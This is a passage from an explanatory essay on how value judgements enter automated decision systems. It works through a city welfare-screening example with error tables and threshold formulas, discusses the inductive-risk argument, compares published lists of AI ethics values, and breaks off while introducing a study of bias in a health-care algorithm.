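# Values in automated decision-making and how they conflict

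## What an automated decision system is and where value judgements enter it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation to a human who decides. Welfare offices use these systems to pick out claims for checking, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and tax agencies use them to choose whom to audit. Employers use them to sort job applications, hospitals to rank patients, and some courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. The software can be a checklist or a few fixed rules, but many systems now use machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to records of past cases so that it can predict outcomes in new ones. Public bodies and firms adopt these systems to save money and staff time, and in the hope of treating like cases alike.

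People also want an automated decision system to spread its errors fairly, preserve people's privacy and serve those in need, and they want whoever runs it to answer to the public. Each of these is a value, meaning a property people think a system should have or an end they think it should serve. Together with accuracy and low cost, they fall roughly into computational, fairness, social and political values.

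Lawmakers and regulators disagree about whether software that only assists a human decision counts as an automated decision system. A US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" with an impact on consumers. A California procurement bill from the 2023–24 session, published in the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, includes scores, classifications and recommendations that only assist human discretion, provided they materially affect people. New York State's *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401*, in effect since December 2025, covers software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, and exempts basic tools such as calculators. California's privacy regulator chose a narrower definition. Its final rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027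 according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links this narrowing to worries about stifling the industry. The broad definition is better for tracing values, because if a clerk follows a score in nearly every case, the people who built the score have done most of the deciding.

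### From the goal to the appeal

A city might use an automated system to screen welfare benefit applications for errors that would make it overpay. When the system flags an application, an official holds the payment and asks for more documents. One applicant might be a cleaner whose hours change from week to week.

The decision about the cleaner begins long before the cleaner applies, when the city picks a goal. By choosing to prevent overpayment, the city puts public money ahead of finding people who receive less than the law allows them, even though it could have searched the same files for them. The city also takes a risk by using prediction for that goal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the consequences of drawing the wrong lesson from the Fragile Families Challenge, a research contest in which models predicted life outcomes only weakly. If officials wrongly conclude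 that lives are hard to predict, policy stays less effective and less consistent than it could be, while wrongly concluding that lives are easy to predict leads them to harm the people a programme exists for and misspend public money.

Next the engineers need a target variable, the recorded outcome that they train the model to predict. It is often a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Here it is "an official found an error that would cause overpayment", which treats a misread payslip and a deliberate lie as the same wrong. The engineers then assemble data and judge what the city may fairly hold against an applicant, such as past debts or an address. When they choose a model, they judge how much accuracy they would give up for one that an official can explain.

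The model gives the cleaner's application a score of 0.35, meaning an estimated 35% chance of an error. Choosing whether to show the official that figure, a rank or a red light means judging how much of the uncertainty to pass on. The system acts on scores above a set threshold. The cleaner's application would go through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2, so whoever sets the threshold judges how many people the city may wrongly delay for each error it catches. The city must also choose an action, such as holding the payment or telephoning to check the hours, and so decide what burden to put on someone who, by its own estimate, has probably made no error.

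In the human review, an official may overrule the flag. When managers set the time allowed for each file, they judge how much individual attention they owe an applicant. The last stage is the appeal. The city's rules on who must prove what, and who goes without money in the meantime, rest on a judgement about which side should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that machine-learning systems carry values much as human decisions do, because people cannot build them without making trade-offs, where more of one property means less of another. According to Sterkenburg's (2025) summary in *Values in Machine Learning*, Biddle finds value judgements at six stages of development, from framing the problem to deciding how open to be at deployment.

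### One thousand applications

Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications, 500 from people in group A and 500 from people in group B (two nationalities, say, or two age groups). Of these, 300 contain an error that would cause overpayment, 100 in A and 200 in B. A group's base rate is the share of it that has a given outcome, in this case such an error, so the base rate is 20% in A, 40% in B and 30% overall. The system flags 300 applications, and 180 of those contain such an error.

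| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all applications that the system sorts correctly, is (180 + 580) / 1,000, or 76%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of applications with an error that the system flags, which is 180 of 300, or 60%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applications that contain an error, also 180 of 300, or 60%. These two rates are equal only because the city flags 300 applications and 300 contain an error. The false positive rate is the share of error-free applications that the system flags, which is 120 of 700, or about 17%.

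A city that flagged nobody would catch no errors, but it would still score 70% on accuracy because it would be right about the 700 error-free applications. That is within six points of the real system and better than flagging 300 applications at random, which would catch only about 90 errors and score about 58%. Accuracy counts a missed overpayment and a wrongly held payment as one mistake each. Treating them as equally bad is a value judgement, and a city that judges its system by accuracy alone makes it, perhaps without noticing.

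If the city lowers the threshold so that the system flags 400 applications, 210 of them correctly, detection rises to 70%, but precision falls to 52.5% and accuracy to 72%. The city then wrongly delays 190 people instead of 120. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), which models the losses of firms that rely on classifiers, treats this as the fundamental trade-off in sorting cases into two classes: moving the threshold to reduce misses raises the number of false alarms, and each kind of error has its own costs.

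### How a threshold prices errors

Let p be the probability that an application contains an error, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the application brings an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, since the flag is a mistake only if there is no error. Letting it through brings an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper course when

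p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, that is, when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the city should hold the cleaner's payment at a score of 0.35 even though the application is probably in order.

The formula applies a general rule that Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the act with the greatest expected value. Jeffrey notes that knowing the ratios of certain differences in value is enough to choose between two acts. The city therefore doesn't have to put a sum of money on a family's month without benefit, but it must decide how many such months are as bad as one overpayment, and data can't determine that number.

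The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the value judgement that a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.8 is right only for someone who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone at the city has ever thought so. If the city picks its threshold because the inspectors can handle 300 files, that judgement is made when the budget for inspectors is set.

The weights given to each kind of mistake can determine which setting is best, and even whether to run the system. The table gives the weighted total of mistakes under three policies for the 1,000 applications, counting each mistake of the less serious kind as one unit.

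| Policy | Equal costs | Miss four times as costly | False alarm twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Flag 300, right about 180 | 240 | 600 | 360 |
| Flag 400, right about 210 | 280 | 550 | 470 |

The best option is different in each column. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the city does best with the less accurate of its two settings. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the city would do better to flag nobody than to use either setting.

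The formula assumes that the scores are sound probabilities and that a given mistake is equally bad whoever suffers it, which is doubtful when one family has savings and another has none. It also minimises the average loss, which is only one possible aim. *Algorithmic Insurance* sets thresholds to limit the worst losses, those in the tail of the distribution. Another rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, minimises the largest risk. Jeffrey considers it very pessimistic, but a city that is more worried about ruining one household than delaying fifty might still prefer something like it.

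### The neutrality claim and the argument from inductive risk

Many people think of automated decision systems as neutral. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs can make decisions free from human bias, while 58% thought that programs will always reflect it. The idea of neutral software is attractive because software applies the same arithmetic to every file, without personal loyalties or grudges.

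Johnson distinguishes three readings of the claim that an automated decision system is value-free. The first is that no human values enter the system, which is false because the data reflect society's injustices. The second is that engineers, given such data, make only technical choices. The third is that a perfect engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could in principle build a value-free system. Johnson argues against the third reading, because if even a perfect engineer must rely on values, so must every other engineer.

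The main argument comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For ethical reasons, Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

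The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, recounts how Hempel divided the results of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis into four: accepted and true, rejected and false, accepted but false, and rejected but true. These are the four cells of the city's table. Hempel held that a sensible rule for acceptance must put a value on each cell, but that a value judgement is never evidence for the hypothesis itself. So the city's wish to save money can at most justify checking at a lower probability of error, and is no reason to believe that the cleaner made one.

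Douglas extends the argument to the stages of research before a hypothesis is accepted. Researchers testing whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals must set a level of statistical significance, the threshold a difference between dosed and undosed animals must meet before they attribute it to the dose. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms, and researchers cannot reduce both without changing the experiment. They can also make mistakes in choosing a method, deciding which data are sound, and interpreting the data. Douglas argues that wherever such a mistake could hurt people, good reasoning must take that harm into account.

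The argument applies to software with little change, because flagging the cleaner amounts to accepting a hypothesis about the cleaner. Johnson imagines a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be a nuisance but acceptable for switching on office lights, whereas we should demand near perfection if the program keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Biddle uses the same argument for software that predicts reoffending. In the student thesis *Why Algorithmic Decision Making Is Not Value-Neutral*, Biekart (2023) uses similar arguments to map where values enter, and applies the map to the risk profiles Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud.

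### Can the engineer just report probabilities?

A natural reply is that the engineer should only report that the cleaner's application has a 35% chance of an error, and the city council should decide what to do about it. Elected officials would then make the value judgements, and the estimate itself would not involve any.

Jeffrey proposed this division of labour for science in 1956, though not as a fully satisfactory position. He argued that the same hypothesis can be put to different uses, which call for different degrees of certainty. One might be sure enough that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. No single standard of acceptance fits the hypothesis, so the scientist should supply only the probability. This is partly right for the city, which could use the cleaner's 0.35 to stop a payment or to offer help with the form. A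 mistake does far less harm when the city is only offering help. Johnson thinks the same defence is available to the makers of COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Their guide places the score in assessment, the first step of case management, and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners, who might use the score to decide on bail or to direct help to people likely to reoffend.

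Rudner foresaw the reply and answered that to state a probability of 35% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 35%. This answer seems too quick. Jeffrey's defenders respond that people simply have degrees of confidence, without accepting anything, and Johnson allows that a computer might come closer to this ideal than a human scientist does. Johnson's better points are about how systems are used in practice. Most deployed systems go on to classify people, and research on risk scores in courts indicates that the scores influence judges, whatever their makers intended. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientists must communicate their results. If the council's dashboard can show only green, amber and red, somebody still has to choose the threshold at which amber begins.

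The steps before the threshold provide a stronger objection to the reply. The council's 35% is the probability of whatever the engineers chose as their target, which could be an error of any size, a large error or a deliberate one. The figure also depends on what information they let the model use. For example, a crude group-blind model of the 1,000 applications might give everyone a score of 0.3, while a group-only model gives everyone in A a score of 0.2 and everyone in B a score of 0.4. Both are correct in the sense that, among the applications with a given score, exactly that share contains an error. Yet if the council counts a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, and so sets the threshold at 0.25, the group-blind model flags all 1,000 applicants while the group-only model flags all 500 in B and nobody in A. The group-only model does predict better, but an engineer who chooses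 it for that reason has judged that better prediction is reason enough to count people's group against them, and has done so before the council sees any number.

Judgements about how bad each kind of mistake is can also affect the score. To train a model, engineers choose a loss function, a formula for how heavily each kind of mistake counts during training. If they use the standard loss function for probabilities but give applications with an error four times the weight, an application that the unweighted model would score at 0.2 now scores (4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8), which is 0.5. A council that takes the scores at face value and sets the threshold at 0.5, believing that this weighs both mistakes equally, is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Sterkenburg reports that another philosopher, Karaca, locates the social values in such models mainly in this kind of cost-sensitive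 training.

An engineer can avoid that trap by training without weights and checking the scores against outcomes, but the council would still have to know to ask for this. Douglas objects to leaving values to the users of science because researchers take risks at early stages that never come before public decision-makers, and people cannot weigh a choice they do not know about.

It does not follow that every line of code is an ethical decision. Sterkenburg mostly sets inductive risk aside and criticises another of Johnson's arguments, that no firm line divides epistemic values (marks of good reasoning such as accuracy and simplicity) from social and political ones. Designers often have ordinary epistemic reasons for their choices. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, they included knowledge about shapes because it made correct readings more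 likely. For instance, they assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. They made other choices, such as the exact measure of error, partly for mathematical convenience, and the evidence did not require those choices. Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable once designers turn theory into a working system, but would place the choice of outputs and loss function in the formulation of the problem, before the learning starts, while conceding that the boundary blurs in real projects. If that is right, a council needs to ask what event the score refers to, what information went in, how training weighted the mistakes, and who decided that the model was good enough to use, but it does not need to audit all the mathematics.

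## Which values are listed, and why no list is complete

A council that asks its engineers these questions also needs some idea of which values to look for in the answers. Researchers, companies and public bodies have drawn up dozens of lists that could help. The lists overlap a good deal, but they differ in what they leave out and in what they treat as one value or several. Some of the more careful compilers say their own lists are incomplete.

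### Four groups and the values that straddle them

Computational values are standards of technical performance, including accuracy, efficiency, robustness (the system keeps working when the data are noisy or someone tries to fool it) and generalisation (it works on new cases). Fairness values are standards for how a system distributes benefits, burdens and errors among people and groups, such as equal treatment, non-discrimination and priority for the worst off. Social values concern what is good for the people affected and their communities, including privacy, dignity, welfare, autonomy, care and solidarity. Political values are standards for the use of power, including accountability, democratic control, legitimacy (a decision-maker's right to make the decision) and contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed).

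In the cleaner's case, the computational question is whether the score of 0.35 is right. The fairness question is whether the city delays payments to people with irregular hours more often than to others whose applications are just as sound. The social questions are how the household lives in the meantime and whether the city was entitled to look at its old debts. The political questions are whether anyone with the authority to approve the screening did so, and whom the cleaner can appeal to.

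This grouping is for convenience, and others are possible. AlgorithmWatch's *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (2017), for instance, splits social goods into a "societal frame" and collective goods. Under any grouping, several values belong in more than one group.

Accuracy is a moral value as well as a computational one. If the city's records wrongly give the cleaner a second job, the mistake wrongs the cleaner, and if such mistakes cluster in one ethnic group, they amount to discrimination. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020), in *Algorithms and values in justice and security*, describe how inaccurate data can lead to unequal treatment in policing and the courts. They also point out that people understand accuracy differently depending on their moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would weigh the good that correct predictions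 do against the harm that mistaken ones do. Someone who starts from duties would ask whether the police still treat each person as innocent until they have enough proof. A virtue ethicist would ask whether officers who rely on the algorithm can stay honest and trustworthy. Error rates give the consequentialist much of the information they need, but the other two also need to know how officers treat people.

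Transparency fits all four groups because people want it for different reasons. Engineers need to see inside a model to find its faults. Applicants who know the criteria can check that officials applied the same ones to everybody, and may feel that respect requires an honest explanation. The council needs the information to hold the welfare office to account. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found a similar range of reasons in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Most present transparency as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some stress its legal benefits or say it builds trust, and a few link it to participation and democracy.

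Contestability is a political value in this grouping, but the Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *Guiding Values for the Use of Automated Decision-Making Systems* puts the means to challenge unfair treatment under the heading "Fair, Equitable and Just". The same heading includes protecting people from being left behind by a focus on economic efficiency. This treats efficiency as a possible threat to fairness, although an efficient office can also pay families sooner.

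### How people compiled the main lists

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* dates it to the mid-1990s. In 2006 the method's founder, Batya Friedman, and colleagues published a list of values for information systems in general, which Hayes and colleagues quote. The thirteen values are privacy, autonomy, informed consent, identity, human welfare, trust, courtesy, calmness, accountability, freedom from bias, universal usability, ownership and property, and environmental sustainability. Later lists largely omit courtesy and calmness, which is unfortunate because a badly worded letter from a benefit office can undermine both.

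Other researchers compile their lists from principles that organisations have already written. Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. They labelled passages with codes such as "explainability" or "redress", then merged the codes into eleven principles. No principle appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and solidarity in only six. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) sorted 47 principles into eight themes. They compared 36 prominent documents, according to the Social Science Research Council's notice about the project, also titled *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) lists the themes as human control of technology, the promotion of human values, safety and security, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination,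 transparency and explainability, accountability, and professional responsibility. It also reports that just under half of the documents referred to human rights.

Such counts vary widely. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several. One review reduced 47 principles from six documents to five, another found three on which 22 guidelines converge, and a third found ten in 27 guidelines. The paper also describes a review whose compilers added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to make the result more comprehensive, although none of the studies they reviewed explicitly mentioned them. The addition may well have been sensible, but it means the total partly reflects what the compilers thought should be included.

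A count also measures only how often the organisations that publish guidelines mention a value. Solidarity appears in six documents, but that is not evidence that it matters less than transparency to someone waiting for a benefit payment.

Hayes and colleagues chose values by reasoning from the kind of technology and the setting. They argue that policing exists to protect people's moral rights, including those of suspects, so their list includes autonomy, fairness and privacy. Algorithms are often opaque, which can hide mistakes and leave decisions without a justification or anyone responsible for them, so the list also includes transparency, accountability and accuracy. It includes ownership because owning a system carries responsibilities. They say these seven values are not exhaustive and that others could name or group them differently. The advantage of this method over a count is that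 readers can see why each value is included and dispute the reason.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, asked what researchers in the field actually praise. They took 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, half of the sample period being 2008–09 and half 2018–19, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with any value that the sentence presented as desirable, and arrived at 59 values. These were the most common:

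| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The team had started from a set of ethical principles and looked for these by name, which makes their absence a firmer finding. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no social need, and only two mentioned that the work could do harm.

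The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, but agreed much better on which values were most common. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), the 2021 version of the study put performance at 87%, still the most common value.

The study covers research papers rather than working systems, and a paper about a faster training method may have no particular reason to discuss justice. But engineers bring habits from the research literature to their jobs. Birhane and colleagues observe that researchers consistently define performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, with every case weighted equally. A city that judges its welfare screening by plain accuracy uses the same definition. The papers also used "efficiency" more narrowly than the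 word suggests. Of those that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, and the researchers more often wanted efficiency so that they could build bigger models.

Biekart's taxonomy, by contrast, sorts values by where they play a role in an automated decision system, as well as by what they are and how they enter it. Sorting by location helps a developer or regulator find the judgements in a particular system. They need to know whether someone settled the privacy question when choosing the data or left it until deployment, but not whether privacy is classed as a social or political value.

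### A circle of values

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arrange eleven values in a circle. They took the idea from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who placed ten basic personal values in a circle so that neighbours share a motive and opposites compete. Yurrita and colleagues began with the themes in the review by Fjeld and colleagues, added values from other reviews and sorted the result into four categories:

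| Category | Values | Opposite category |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Privacy, security, performance | Openness |
| Openness | Transparency, explainability | Conservation |
| Universalism | Respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment |
| Individual empowerment | Contestability, human control, human agency | Universalism |

Privacy is closely related to security because both protect sensitive information, but it is opposed to explainability because an explanation can reveal data about other people. Universalism means treating everyone alike and serving society as a whole, while individual empowerment means giving the person affected by a decision the means to object. In the city's case, if an official approves the cleaner's payment because the cleaner made a persuasive call, the official has empowered one person but may have been unfair to a quieter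 applicant with the same hours.

The circle helps a designer who has picked one value see where trouble is likely, but it's less convincing as a general account of how values conflict. Privacy and performance are in the same category, yet deleting old addresses to protect applicants' privacy could make the city's predictions worse. Publishing the code could help outsiders find mistakes in it, even though transparency and performance are in opposite categories. Schwartz's theory is also supported by surveys of how people rank their values, while Yurrita and colleagues arranged theirs by analysing documents, so closeness on their circle isn't based on measurement.

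Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, find that their seven values conflict only when people realise them in a particular system, not inherently. For example, transparency clashes with ownership when a vendor keeps its code secret, and increasing fairness can reduce accuracy under one technical solution but not another. If they are right, a designer should try to remove a conflict before deciding which value to compromise. Showing values as fixed opposites on a circle could discourage that effort, although Yurrita and colleagues present this arrangement as a starting point for discussion.

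### Two lists of eleven, item by item

The lists by Jobin and colleagues and by Yurrita and colleagues both have eleven items, but a side-by-side comparison shows that the equal totals mean little. The table uses the codes that Jobin and colleagues merged into each principle and the more specific criteria that Yurrita and colleagues give for each value. The number after each principle is how many of the 84 documents contain it.

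| Jobin and colleagues | Yurrita and colleagues | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (73) | Transparency; explainability | One item becomes two |
| Justice and fairness (68) | Fairness; non-discrimination; contestability | Challenge and redress become a separate value |
| Non-maleficence (60) | Security | Resisting attacks has a place; avoiding harm in general does not |
| Responsibility (60) | No item | Saying who is accountable is one of the ways to support contestability |
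| Privacy (47) | Privacy | Consent moves here from freedom and autonomy |
| Beneficence (41) | Respect for public interest | A new criterion covers whether the technology is desirable at all |
| Freedom and autonomy (34) | Human agency; human control | Opting out and overriding a decision fall under separate values |
| Trust (28) | No item | Omitted |
| Sustainability (14) | No item | Divided between public interest (environmental impact) and performance (energy use) |
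| Dignity (13) | No item | Omitted |
| Solidarity (6) | No item | Omitted |
| No item | Performance | Correct predictions gain a place |

Privacy is the only value that has the same name across the lists and matches a single item, though what it covers still differs. The guidelines have no item for performance, which is striking because Birhane and colleagues found it in 96% of the research papers they examined. Perhaps the organisations behind the guidelines assumed that a system would work, or thought of a system that doesn't work as a kind of harm.

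These differences would matter to the cleaner. An inspector who used the guidelines' principles might check the privacy notice and the complaints procedure without asking whether the flags are any better than chance. An inspector who used the circle would ask about error rates and overrides, but would have no reminder to ask whether the officials treat an honest applicant as a suspect in their letter. Neither list includes legitimacy or care, so both inspectors could overlook whether the city should be making this decision and whether anyone there will help the cleaner with the form.

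### Why a longer list would not settle the matter

In 2007 two scholars of public administration, Torben Beck Jørgensen and Barry Bozeman, tried something close to merging all the lists. *Public Values: An Inventory* gathers 72 values from the research literature on government and groups them into seven clusters. The values range from the rule of law to friendliness, and justice, equity and fairness are separate entries. A welfare office would also find timeliness there, which few AI guidelines include. But the inventory raises the same doubts as the shorter lists about where one value stops and another begins.

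Values have no natural unit, which is part of why no list is complete. Fjeld and colleagues' eight themes and 47 principles describe the same documents at different levels of detail. Yurrita and colleagues go into more detail, moving from a value such as privacy to a criterion such as the right to erase one's data, and then to something one can inspect, such as a form for objecting to data collection. A compiler can stop at any of these levels. A list with the single entry "do what is good" would leave nothing out, but nobody could use it to choose a threshold. A list with entries specific enough to guide a decision will omit something.

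Lists also mix means with ends, which Hayes and colleagues try to separate. They class accuracy and ownership as supporting values, which mainly serve other values, and autonomy as a final value, which the others serve. Fairness, privacy, and accountability with transparency are intermediary values, which both serve other values and are served by them. The sorting depends on the setting, and they stress that a supporting value may still be worth having for its own sake. The categories overlap somewhat even in their own setting, because they class officers' autonomy as a final value but also say that it supports accountability.

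The mixture does damage when someone adds up the items. Suppose the city gave its screening system a point for each of the circle's eleven values that it improved. A clear letter explaining the flag could earn points for transparency, explainability, contestability and human agency. Paying the cleaner during the check might earn only one, for public interest. The letter would score higher mostly because the list includes several steps towards a fair hearing and hardly mentions having money to live on.

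Even a single entry on a list, such as fairness, can contain several values. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) surveys how different disciplines use the word. US lawyers may mean that nobody treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, that a seemingly neutral rule doesn't fall much harder on one group without good reason, or that a person gets a proper hearing. Some philosophers mean a distribution of goods that people would accept without knowing their own place in society. Social scientists look at how institutions and power shaped people's opportunities before any decision. Mathematicians who study how to divide a cake may call a division fair if nobody prefers another person's slice. Computer scientists have many statistical definitions, some of which a system cannot meet at the same time.

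Two people can therefore agree that the city's system must be fair and still want incompatible things. Mulligan and colleagues think this happened in the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, which came partly from unclear standards of fairness. They offer six headings under which people can say what they mean by fairness, but don't choose a correct meaning themselves. The headings are the theory behind the idea, its relationship to society, what counts as unfairness, whom it protects, what it provides, and the context. In the city's case, using these headings would show whether "fair" refers to the flags, the hearing or the benefit rules themselves. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues that even the accepted mathematical definitions of privacy, fairness and transparency are imperfect stand-ins for those values, and can give the impression that a system already embodies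 a value when it doesn't.

Which values matter also depends on the setting. The presumption of innocence is central to policing but has no obvious role in setting a life-insurance premium, where the confidentiality of medical records matters more. Need counts in welfare decisions in a way it wouldn't in a decision about whom to promote. A list that fits one of these settings will omit values that matter in another, and a list meant for all of them will include some that are irrelevant in most.

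The lists also change over time. Friedman and colleagues included environmental sustainability among their thirteen values in 2006, but Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of 84 documents in 2019. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that in 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made it one of ten principles in a recommendation that 193 states adopted. UNESCO also included awareness and literacy, which has no counterpart among Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles or Friedman and colleagues' thirteen values. One document doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that an organisation can give an existing value more prominence and add a new one within a few years.

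### Who draws up the list

Which values a list includes depends a good deal on who compiles it and where. In Jobin and colleagues' collection, 34 of the 84 documents came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies. Private companies issued 19 documents, and federations of trade unions issued one. Solidarity was mentioned six times, and it might have been mentioned more often if the federations had issued 19 documents and the companies one.

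Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues made a similar complaint about value sensitive design in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009). They argued that a ready-made classification steers designers towards values they already have names for, and wanted designers to begin by finding out what the people concerned care about. Alan Borning, who helped compile the 2006 list, came to share some of these worries. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller recommended that anyone who presents such a list make clear whose it is and what culture it comes from, and give participants a stronger voice.

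These criticisms are reasonable, but they also apply to local discovery. The city interviews only some of the applicants and other people it affects, and people may not mention a value until someone violates it. Few applicants would think to ask for robustness. A neighbourhood can also have prejudices that a universal principle of non-discrimination would rightly override. Lists and conversations have different blind spots, which is a reason to use both.

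The tools used to compile a list can also limit which values it includes. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling and found that keyword searches and simple classifiers missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a detailed scheme to many more fields, but only to abstracts, where researchers have little room for more than their main selling points.

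### What an incomplete list is good for

A list of values can be useful even if it is incomplete. A pilot's checklist leaves out most of what a pilot knows, but it still prevents crashes. How much the gaps matter depends on what people use the list for.

The least demanding use of a list of values is as a prompt. Yurrita and colleagues imagine a team building software to accept or refuse applications for life insurance. The team members have read that a model should be fair and leave room for human control, but cannot tell what they have missed. A list helps them if it includes a value they would not have thought of. Overlapping entries do little harm, and odd ones such as calmness are worth including. The team needs time to think about how each entry applies to its own case, and people outside the team, including applicants, who can add to the list. The main danger is that the team stops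 thinking once it reaches the end of the list.

A list used as a minimum that every system must meet before it is switched on can cover a narrower range of values, but its entries must meet stricter conditions. Each entry must be definite enough for an inspector to say that a system fails it. For example, "no one loses a payment before a person has read the file" is definite enough, unlike "respect dignity". It must also be possible to meet all the entries at once, which limits what the list can include because some definitions of fairness exclude each other. Somebody must have the power to stop a system that fails. Everyone must also understand that passing the minimum does not make a system good, or people will treat whatever the list omits as permitted. Hayes and colleagues use their seven values partly in this way, suggesting that designers promote one or two while respecting all seven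 at least to some minimal degree.

Grading AI systems is the most demanding use of a list of values. Yurrita and colleagues mention a framework from the AI Ethics Impact Group for rating AI systems, modeled on the energy-efficiency labels on household appliances. An overall grade would have to cover everything important, count nothing twice and give each entry a defensible weight. The lists described here fall far short of that, and it's hard to see how any list could do it. Separate ratings for privacy or energy use are more modest and more believable, as long as nobody combines them into one score.

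A practical objection would apply even to a complete list. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports the criticism that writing frameworks has distracted people from putting them into practice, and finds little evidence that the frameworks have changed how developers design systems. Surveys suggest that developers generally understand at least some of the ethical implications of their work but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first. If so, adding a twelfth value to the city's list would help less than giving one official the time to review the existing eleven and the authority to delay the launch.

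## Choosing what to predict: measured accuracy and the purpose of the decision

An official with the authority to delay the city's launch could start by asking what the model predicts. Its target is whether an official found an error, which can differ from whether there was one because officials sometimes overlook errors or mistake honest entries for them. Such stand-ins are common because the things people care about are hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Measured accuracy is how well a model predicts the stand-in, so a model can pass every test its engineers run and still do little for the purpose that justified building it.

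A model can have high measured accuracy and still serve the purpose of the decision poorly, in three ways. The label, meaning the recorded value of the target variable in each past case, may measure the wrong thing. Earlier decisions may have determined whose outcomes were recorded, a problem known as selective labels. And a correct prediction about a person doesn't show which action would help that person.

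To see why a correct prediction isn't enough, suppose the city has one adviser who can telephone applicants while they fill in the form. One applicant has a 50% chance of making an error, which a call would lower only to 45%, because the trouble lies with an employer's late payslips. The cleaner has a 35% chance, which a call would lower to 15%. If the city ranks people by risk, the adviser calls the first applicant and prevents 0.05 errors on average. If it ranks them by the effect of the call,

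P(error without a call) − P(error with a call),

the adviser calls the cleaner and prevents 0.20. A risk score gives the probability without a call. To learn the probability with one, the city would have to call some applicants and not others, preferably at random, and compare the results.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and training target, which outsiders rarely get, and could link them to later health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The data covered 2013 to 2015.

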